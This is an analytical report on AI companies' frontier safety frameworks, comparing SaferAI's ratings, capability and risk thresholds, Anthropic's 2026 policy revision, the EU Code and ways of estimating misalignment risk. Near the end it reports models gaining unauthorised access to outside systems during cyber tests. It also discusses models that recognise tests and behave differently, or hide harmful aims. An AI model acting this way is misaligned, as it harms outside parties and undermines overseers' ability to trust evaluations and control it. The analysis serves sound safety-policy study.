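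The three totals can be roughly reconstructed from the published scores. xAI seems to have scored zero on the other tolerance criteria, so its 50% for wording must account for the whole 13%, implying that wording carries about a quarter of the weight. Meta's 75% for wording contributes about 20 points, and its 10% for quantification adds two or three. OpenAI gets about 13 points for wording and three for quantification, which makes 16%.

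This arithmetic partly explains why every score is so low. A company that described its tolerance perfectly in words, but gave no probability and did not explain how it chose the level, would score only about 26%. The weights reflect SaferAI's preference for numbers, so a reader who thinks a careful description is enough for now has less reason to worry about a score of 20%.

The scores are generous in another respect. Meta lists the disasters it wants to prevent but doesn't say how unlikely it must make them, and it is vague about their severity. The credit for quantification is also odd. OpenAI earned its 10% by defining severe harm in deaths and dollars. Meta earned the same 10% for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits, while xAI apparently got nothing for a severity definition as numerical as OpenAI's. Meta's lead over the other two does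 not mean it has come closer to stating an acceptable level of risk.

SaferAI also looked for evidence of how companies had chosen their risk tolerances, and found almost none. Nearly all scored 0% on consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators, and on justifying departures from other industries' norms. Google DeepMind received 10% on the first criterion because it draws on research and industry forums when it sets its capability levels.

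### From tolerance to thresholds

A company without a stated risk tolerance can still set good thresholds for its models and safeguards, and companies scored somewhat better on these. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50% for describing capability thresholds in words. Numerical thresholds are rare, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for them. OpenAI has one for AI that improves itself. A model crosses it if progress equal to the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, sustained for several months.

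Most companies track only what their models can do. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less on monitoring outside conditions, such as the skill of potential attackers or the falling cost of getting dangerous help from a model. This omission is serious because a model's risk depends partly on who has access to it.

Safeguard thresholds are clearest for model theft. G42 scored 90% for describing how secure a model must be at each level of capability. Google DeepMind scored 75% for this, and 50% for tying its requirements to RAND's graded security levels. Thresholds for misuse by customers are harder to specify. OpenAI scored highest, at 75%, for setting three goals: safeguards should resist jailbreaks, monitoring should catch harmful use, and only vetted users should have access to the riskiest abilities. But no company scored above 10% for setting a measurable target, such as a jailbreak success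 rate below 1%.

None of the twelve companies showed that its safeguards would keep residual risk within its tolerance once a model reached a given capability. Google DeepMind came closest, scoring 50% because it gives reasons for its security levels. It argues, for instance, that thieves who stole a model able to speed up AI research could use it to build more powerful models, with lasting effects on society. This supports requiring more security but doesn't establish how much is enough. Nine companies scored 10% or less.

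Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50% for their policies on halting when they cannot meet a safeguard threshold, the highest mark any company received. xAI heavily qualifies its policy, saying only that it "may temporarily" shut a system down. Anthropic has since removed its promise to pause unilaterally, so its score is out of date.

### Promises, conduct and quality

SaferAI's scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a careless company with a detailed framework may outscore a careful one with a short framework. xAI promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. An early draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests when it came out in July 2025. The final version, in August, omitted them. Raters can mark xAI down for vagueness in the final text, but that score won't reflect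 that Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds.

Rewarding firm wording may also encourage companies to promise more than they will do. Williams and Freund at GovAI, discussing Anthropic's 2026 revision, think it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. On SaferAI's scale, a company that replaced an unrealistic promise with an honest "may" would lose points. Stelling and colleagues reasonably answer that outsiders cannot hold a company to a "may". On some criteria, they also give credit for outside audits, which can establish what a company does regardless of what its framework promises.

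They do want companies to explain such changes. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, it changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old threshold compared the speedup with the 2020–2024 rate and gave "2x" as an example, while the new one refers to "historical rates". The new version also allowed the company to consider competitors' models when judging risk. SaferAI lowered its scores for risk tolerance and thresholds in response. Google DeepMind did not clearly justify the changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pause commitment.

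The ratings also credit companies for making a commitment, regardless of how good it is. A company that said it would accept a 20% yearly chance of a million deaths would meet the criterion for a quantitative tolerance as fully as one that set its limit at one in a million. The first company would probably lose points for not justifying its figure, but elsewhere in the ratings a capability threshold set far too high can earn full marks.

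### Whose standard, and how precise

The benchmark is SaferAI's own framework, and Campos and Papadatos helped write both that framework and the study. A low score therefore partly measures disagreement with SaferAI. A developer that considers the probability of a catastrophe impossible to estimate loses points for refusing to state one, even if it argues its case well. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark an aspiration and defend it by arguing that regulators and investors may expect AI companies to meet the standards of other dangerous industries. They also note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU's Code of Practice, and that GovAI's 2023 expert survey supports many of the criteria.

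*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different standard of seven broad criteria, with 21 indicators and six grades. Its criteria include robustness, which comes closer to assessing quality but relies more on the grader's judgment. Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that does well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too, but have not tested this.

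SaferAI's help with G42's framework, which the study discloses in footnotes, is a more direct conflict of interest. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and scored 90% for its risk committee, where no other company scored above 25%. But G42 was among the companies that scored below 10% on risk tolerance, so SaferAI did not favour it on the point SaferAI cares about most. The low score also means that a company can take SaferAI's advice and still publish a framework without a stated limit.

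Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The text of the study gives OpenAI 39% for governance in one place, while the table gives 35%. With the higher figure, OpenAI would tie with Anthropic for first place. Scores have also changed without revisions to the frameworks. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but its score for risk identification rose from 27% in the mid-2025 ratings to 32% in the study. Meta's fell from 33% to 23%, although Stelling and colleagues list only xAI and Google DeepMind as having revised their frameworks during the assessment. A ten-point change in one dimension changes the overall score by 2.5 points, more than the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind.

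Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the rival scorecard AI Lab Watch, similarly writes in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he doesn't "feel great about the numbers" and regards his own scorecard mostly as a collection of information. In SaferAI's ratings, too, the quotations and reasons behind each score are more useful than the totals.

### Other indices

SaferAI rates Meta one point above Google DeepMind. Two other assessments rate Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch gives it 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave it 2.08 and Meta 1.10 in December 2025, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

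Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. The other indices also consider safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind is stronger, while Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release. Scope can explain only part of the difference, because the Institute also grades frameworks separately, using SaferAI's indicators, and there it gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+, the reverse of SaferAI's ranking. SaferAI uses fixed weights, while the Institute's reviewers decide for themselves which indicators matter most.

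By summer 2026, after Google DeepMind and Meta had both revised their frameworks, the gap between their grades had narrowed, with Google DeepMind at a C and Meta at a C-. Anthropic led with a B-, followed by OpenAI with a C+. xAI got a D.

The Future of Life Institute's summer Index reaches largely the same conclusions about thresholds as SaferAI. Its reviewers complain that the shortage of numbers leaves the public unsure what evidence would lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. The Institute advises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and tie them to tiers of risk, and wants OpenAI to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the underlying evidence, which weakens the agreement as support for its ratings. One of the seven reviewers, Robert Trager, also works with GovAI.

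The Index is less exact than SaferAI about what should be quantified, and Meta's April 2026 framework shows why that matters. For two of the framework's three cyber outcomes, a model that scores below a cut-off on a simple set of hacking challenges counts as "moderate or lower" risk, and other models need harder tests. Meta discloses no such cut-offs for chemical and biological weapons. Adding them would make its thresholds numerical, but the thresholds would still not state an acceptable level of risk.

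xAI's framework raises a similar problem. The Institute credits it with numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, which apply after safeguards are in place. These look like the measurable safeguard targets that SaferAI found almost nowhere. But xAI does not connect them to any particular threat scenario, so meeting them says little about the likelihood of harm.

Anthropic comes somewhat closer in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. According to the Index, the framework says that whether residual risk is acceptable depends on the "scale and probability of harm", and it sorts each kind of risk into tiers with safety margins. However, the tiers are defined by what a model can do, and the framework does not state what probability of harm is too high. SaferAI did not score the framework because it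 considered Anthropic's main policy more comprehensive.

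## Why developers rely on capability triggers, and what they have adopted

Several companies that SaferAI scored have explained in their documents why they rely on capabilities instead of probabilities of harm. Anthropic has explained the most, because in February 2026 it gave up a stricter policy and published its reasons.

### The reasons companies give

Developers can test what a model can do, but they have no comparable test for the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks a danger only if the company can measure abilities that correlate closely with the potential for severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum points to the lack of failure records, and Meta's framework leaves quantifying risks and benefits to further research.

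GovAI accepts most of this, which is why it wants risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds rather than replace them. But capabilities can be hard to test too. Anthropic concedes that its threshold for AI that automates AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of progress and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

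In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which saw the unredacted assessment, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not met the threshold by mid-July. On 10 November the company told prospective investors that it had now met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

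METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low catastrophic risk. A capability threshold can therefore be almost as hard to apply as a risk estimate, and crossing it may be weak evidence of how much risk a model poses.

Developers also value capability thresholds because they make clear when staff should act. Google runs early-warning tests so that it can prepare before a model reaches a critical level. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it credited the earlier versions with leading it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes how much coordination the filters took. Engineers had to run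 them cheaply in live products, other staff had to judge customers' requests for exemptions, and partners that offered the models on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. He doubts that Anthropic would have managed this without something like the policy.

This is good evidence for having triggers, but not for omitting a risk threshold. SaferAI's procedure also gives engineers triggers, which it derives from a risk threshold.

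Developers also rely on capability triggers because much of the risk is outside their control. Anthropic's policy emphasises competitors, whose models can cause a catastrophe however careful Anthropic is. GovAI usually responds to this problem by proposing to limit marginal risk, so that a company is responsible only for the risk its own model adds. This settles who is responsible, but it doesn't make the risk easier to estimate, because someone must still work out how many attackers there are and what else they could use.

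In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that developers' choices change the odds of disaster, so AI development is not like a roll of dice with fixed odds. He was not writing about risk thresholds, but his point is compatible with them. A limit on residual risk applies after a developer has made those choices, and developers usually meet it by improving their safeguards.

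### Reasons that outsiders infer

Critics suspect self-interested motives. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that people were debating Anthropic's change of policy at length without mentioning how much money its leaders stood to make from a share offering. Fear of lawsuits is another plausible motive. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop raised it as a reason companies might withhold alarming findings, and a published statement that a company accepts a 1% yearly chance of mass deaths would be at least as hard to defend in court.

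The companies do not give these as their reasons, and nobody can establish motives from a policy document. Karnofsky does discuss commercial considerations openly, however. He writes that safety policies should aim for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", since rules that burden companies heavily for a modest benefit provoke a backlash against all safety work.

The EU's Code of Practice also bases its test of acceptable risk on capabilities, even though its drafters had no models to sell. This is some evidence that the measurement problem is more than an excuse.

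### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model with certain dangerous capabilities required the next set. The company specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more. It described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic thus stated a qualitative limit on risk and used capability thresholds to stay within it.

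Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act too, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

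Despite the ambiguity, Anthropic introduced ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, at a burden it considered reasonable. But the ambiguity weakened the case for anyone else to do the same, at a time when American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Precautions would also have become much harder to take at the next levels. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that the highest grade of protection against model theft is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

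A risk threshold would not have removed these difficulties. The evidence was so ambiguous that Anthropic probably could not have shown whether it was over or under the limit. Applying the limit to the upper end of the estimate might have settled that question, but it would not have persuaded a sceptical government, and it would have made a halt more likely.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most on AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that such AI would not significantly increase anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe, including users backed by leading states and malicious insiders up to the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious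 security research, keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to check them for threats, and regularly assess its models' behaviour.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals, which the company calls public targets and not hard commitments. One was to become, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April. The goal is more concrete than a promise to minimise risk, but it concerns how well Anthropic finds jailbreaks, whereas a KCI derived from a risk threshold would specify how many attacks may get through.

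### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. A month later he began pushing for the revision, and he led the work on it. By his account, the original aims were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices regulators might later require, and build agreement about the dangers. He says a voluntary pause by one company was never a core aim, but he accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had committed to one.

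Karnofsky's main complaint about the old policy is its effect on judgement inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought that models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. As staff understood them, the safeguards due at that point included protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that none had. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

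This is first-hand evidence for a problem GovAI raised in theory: a binding threshold gives a developer a reason to distort the assessment. The problem applies at least as much to SaferAI's proposal, where the obligation to stop would depend on a risk estimate, which leaves more room for judgement than a capability test. An outside assessor would be under less pressure. Karnofsky's remedy is to remove the consequence so that staff can describe the risk honestly, but a company may then continue even when they report that the risk is high.

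He also objects to deriving safeguards from an acceptable level of risk at all. He argues that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as the protections against jailbreaks were. The higher security levels did not fit this description because Anthropic had set them by asking what would make the risk low. Staff were left choosing between efforts that were unlikely to succeed and gradual improvements that would never meet the standard.

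SaferAI would draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts, that a developer should stop if no available safeguard brings the risk below the limit. On this view, a target that nobody can reach is useful because it shows the developer that it should stop. The two sides disagree less about measurement than about whether one company should stop while others continue. Karnofsky believes that in the current political climate, a company that stopped alone would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but does not trust anyone to define them in advance.

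His approach resembles the middle zone of the British nuclear scheme, where cost determines how far an operator must reduce risk. But version 3 of Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of that scheme's upper limit.

### How a Risk Report reaches its verdict

Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't state an acceptable probability of catastrophe or define severity in deaths or dollars. Its figures concern other matters, such as the pace of research, the cost of replacing staff and publication deadlines. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with legal definitions in separate documents.

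In place of a limit, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic sets out the procedure in some detail:

1. Staff with relevant expertise assess each threat, including what the models can do, how they behave and how well the safeguards work. They then judge the absolute risk that remains.
2. They state whether Anthropic has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations for the industry and whether it meets the corresponding standards.
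3. They give an overall assessment of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.
4. Other employees criticise the draft, and usually trusted outsiders do too.
5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

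Two executives therefore judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and no fixed level of risk requires them to say no. The benefits they count can be broad. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic included the advantages of having the company at the frontier, such as making safety practices practical for others and informing the world about AI. Because neither the risks nor the benefits are expressed in units, an outsider cannot work out how much worse the risk would have to be to change the decision.

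Developers may have little evidence for judging whether a model has reached a capability trigger. By February, Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of its tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that its risk reports "quantify risk". But the main conclusions in its August *Risk Report* (2026), including those about misalignment, are stated in words such as "unlikely" and "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, which does not show how large the increase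 was.

The reports have nevertheless revealed facts that a threshold alone would not. Anthropic has to disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it previously described. The August report revealed that 133 million exchanges with contractors took place over eleven months with the bioweapon filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An estimate of residual risk based on the company's description of its filters would have been wrong for those eleven months.

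When Anthropic met the automated research threshold in November, its policy did not require it to stop. The policy now requires an outside reviewer to examine any Risk Report that covers models past the threshold, if the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Some of the promises about competitors also begin to apply. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of the month so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic had reserved the right to do this in its policy since April, but no threshold in the policy required it. The pause is some evidence against the suspicion that a company without a binding rule will never hold back, though Anthropic still decides the conditions for resuming.

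### How critics judged the change

Williams and Freund at GovAI first reacted badly to version 3.0 but viewed it more favourably on closer reading. They compare three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept and honoured its promise to pause, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used an exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk its own models added. The third course, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and offer more transparency.

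They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, doing so would have hurt its reputation more, and a real pause would have alerted the world in a way that a published report will not. They worry less than some because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They think it could have kept more firm commitments with little downside, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability level. They also point out that the company sets its own goals, grades its own progress and mostly decides what to redact.

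Version 3.0 left existing safeguards in place but weakened some future ones. Anthropic moved protection against theft by state-level attackers from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Without explanation, it also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with a reference to cyber operations. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these to cause a catastrophe.

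Other critics focused on trust. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had chosen careers based on it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and that his own writing had always allowed for exceptions. According to a comment on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

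The dispute matters for risk thresholds because a developer could withdraw a numerical threshold from a voluntary policy just as easily. Karnofsky says the revision took a year of effort, but the obstacles were internal, and Anthropic removed the promise before it became hard to keep.

### Clauses about competitors

Exceptions for competition with careless rivals have existed from the start. METR's original proposal would have let a company continue past its limits if others were racing ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2023 policy confined the exception to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version extended it to any case where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

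Version 3 turns the exception round. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them under certain conditions:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises for models past the automated research threshold |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it has one or loses its lead |
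| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Safeguards at least as good as theirs, and delay until it has them |

Anthropic separately promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, but the company won't necessarily delay anything. Neither promise in the table applies if the race is close and some rivals are careless, a situation Anthropic thinks likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky expects these clauses to do little good or harm, since a company can rarely tell how well its rivals protect their models.

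OpenAI's 2025 framework still allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision likewise allowed the company to consider rivals' models.

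Such clauses are incompatible with an absolute limit on a developer's own risk. Suppose Company A accepts at most a 0.5% yearly chance that its model contributes to a catastrophe, and its safeguards keep the risk at 0.4%. Company B then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, with a risk of 2%. If A drops its safeguards too, its own risk rises to about 2%, four times its limit. This breaches an absolute limit whatever B does, but a competitor clause may allow it because attackers whom A turns away could use B's model instead.

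The added risk to the public depends on whether A's model attracts new attackers. If all of its attackers would have used B's model anyway, the total risk hardly changes. If A's model attracts a different set of attackers, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 2.4% to 4%. Company A has to judge which is true, and it has a financial interest in concluding that the risk hardly changes.

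Anthropic argues that strict limits on one company can also raise total risk. If a careful developer stops, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic may be right, but that depends on how much good the careful developer does by continuing to build advanced models, which outsiders can hardly check. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report if a comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision to proceed. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

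The conflict disappears if the same limit binds every developer. Anthropic thinks outside bodies with authority over all frontier companies would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should campaign harder for such rules.

### What the EU Code requires

The Code of Practice comes closest to a common standard, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed it. Measure 4.1, on risk acceptance, requires developers to define tiers of model capability for each major risk they identify. They may add risk estimates or the model's behavioural tendencies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Developers may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, but only if the risk falls outside the Code's four specified categories: chemical, biological, radiological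 and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify why this procedure keeps the risks acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for later gains in ability, weaknesses in its tests and safeguard failures. Under the next measure, it may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with no exception for companies whose rivals are less careful.

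The Code therefore restores the link between acceptable risk and permission to proceed that Anthropic removed from its own policy. But each developer still decides what "acceptable" means, and none has to express it as a probability. OpenAI's and Google's general frameworks answer the main requirements as follows:

| Requirement | OpenAI (2025) | Google (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers based on capability | High and Critical levels | Critical capability levels |
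| Rule for accepting risk | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Acceptable if the model reaches no critical level; otherwise a judgement about safeguards, deployment and other factors |
| Probability of harm that is too high | None | None |

Critical is the highest tier in OpenAI's framework, and in September 2026 the company confirmed that Astra had reached it for cyberattacks. To meet Measure 4.1's requirement for an unreached tier, OpenAI would need to define a further tier for that model, perhaps in the framework it is now rewriting or in a separate document for regulators.

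The Code requires tiers for loss of control, but SaferAI found that Google's 2025 framework acknowledged having no criteria for accepting risk from misalignment. Neither company's rule for accepting risk specifies how large a safety margin is enough. A developer could describe its margin as generous, and the EU's AI Office would have no stated limit to measure it from.

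## Applying risk thresholds to misalignment and loss of control

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend, which at worst could lead to loss of control. Google DeepMind set no explicit criteria for accepting risk at its misalignment levels. This is understandable, because several of the quantities that make it possible to estimate misuse risk have no counterpart for misalignment.

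### Why misalignment is harder to estimate than misuse

In the earlier cyberattack example, an intelligence agency could try to count the groups that might misuse the model. In a misalignment scenario, the model itself is the attacker, and the closest equivalent to that count is the number of tasks people give it. That number is a poor guide to the risk because every copy of a model has the same weights, so if one copy has a hidden aim, the others probably have it too.

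The same average risk per task can produce very different yearly risks, depending on whether the risks are independent across tasks. A hypothetical model performs a million tasks a day, each with an average one-in-a-billion chance of starting a catastrophe. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 31%. But the same average could also come from a one-in-a-thousand chance that training gave the model a harmful aim, which then leads to catastrophe on one task in a million. The yearly chance is then only about 0.1%, but catastrophe is almost certain if the model has the aim. An analyst therefore has to estimate how often training produces such a model, and nobody has a record of that.

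*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

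In nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Incidents | Transcripts or runs examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 43 | About 1 in 5 |
| 3 | 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The incidents differ in kind, but most of the spread in their rates comes from the choice of denominator. A hacking test with live internet access and no cyber safeguards gives a model far more opportunity to do damage than an ordinary training exercise. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe.

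Testing is less informative about misalignment than about misuse. Misuse tests measure what a model can do when testers push it as hard as they can, whereas misalignment tests are meant to show what it will do when nobody is testing it, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful aim. A harmless model passes their test 99% of the time, and a harmful one that does not recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass then lowers their estimate to about 2%. If a harmful model recognises the test and passes 99% of the time too, the estimate stays at 10% however often the assessors repeat the test.

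Some of the harm may also be irreversible. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* explains that, for most reversible threats, the company argues that a model would probably have to make several attempts and that staff would catch at least one in time. Staff with a 50% chance of catching each of five independent attempts would catch at least one 97% of the time, but their chance would be only 50% if a single attempt were enough to do permanent damage. Anthropic still expects to prevent irreversible harm, but it needs a separate argument for that.

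Campos and colleagues point out that loss of control could also occur before release, while a developer is still training a model. An aircraft, by contrast, becomes dangerous to the public when it starts to fly. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal testing. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, while it strengthened its safeguards.

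A limit that applies only to released models would miss such cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, partly addresses this by covering some internal uses where a model might circumvent oversight, as well as externally deployed models.

### Total risk instead of marginal risk

For loss of control, a model's marginal and total risk are the same if the baseline is a world without AI. A developer could still make the marginal risk look small by comparing its model with its previous release or a rival's model.

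That comparison has some justification for misuse, because attackers whom one company turns away can use another company's model. Misalignment is different because making Company A's model safer does not shift a harmful aim to Company B's model. If each company has a 0.5% yearly chance of losing control of its model and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is about 1%, and either company could nearly halve it by eliminating its own risk. Anthropic's argument that a careful developer reduces overall risk by staying at the frontier is about the developer's influence on other companies. That influence may be a reason to accept some risk, but it does not make the developer's own model less likely to cause harm.

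Dividing the risk between successive models is also difficult. Anthropic's report describes eight pathways to catastrophe, and in two of them a current model helps a future misaligned one, either through flaws it leaves in code or through the later model's training data. If next year's model then caused a disaster, part of the risk would be attributable to this year's model. Giving each release its own risk allowance would hide that connection. SaferAI's definition of risk tolerance fits the problem better because it refers to the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems.

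### SaferAI's assurance processes

SaferAI's procedure requires positive evidence of safety once a model is so capable that tests of its abilities can no longer show it is harmless. Campos and colleagues call the methods that could supply this evidence "assurance processes". They want developers to set a key control indicator for these processes, just as for security or resistance to jailbreaks.

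Their example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The indicator could be the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse engineer to a given standard of accuracy. They also mention using interpretability to detect deception, and using formal verification to prove mathematically that a system has some property.

Campos and colleagues admit that as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models, although some researchers were working towards weaker guarantees. They ask developers for credible plans to create such processes, including the assumptions that success would depend on.

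Given this admission, a strict reading of their framework would halt any model with abilities dangerous enough to need assurance, because a developer that cannot reach a required control threshold must stop. Even rapid progress in reverse engineering would not resolve this. A developer that understood 90% of a network's components could put an upper limit on the risk only if someone could estimate the chance that a harmful aim lay in the other 10%.

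### Anthropic's chain of claims

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is the fullest attempt to argue that misalignment risk is acceptable. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic tries to bound the expected catastrophic harm that misaligned behaviour by these models would cause and that nobody would prevent.

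Anthropic divides naturally arising misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known, because staff have seen it. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. For each kind, the expected harm is the product of how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and the chance that safeguards fail to prevent the harm. Anthropic supports the calculation with eight claims:

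| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe misalignment that is unknown and context-dependent | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
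| 6 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The analysis of possible threats | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Low |

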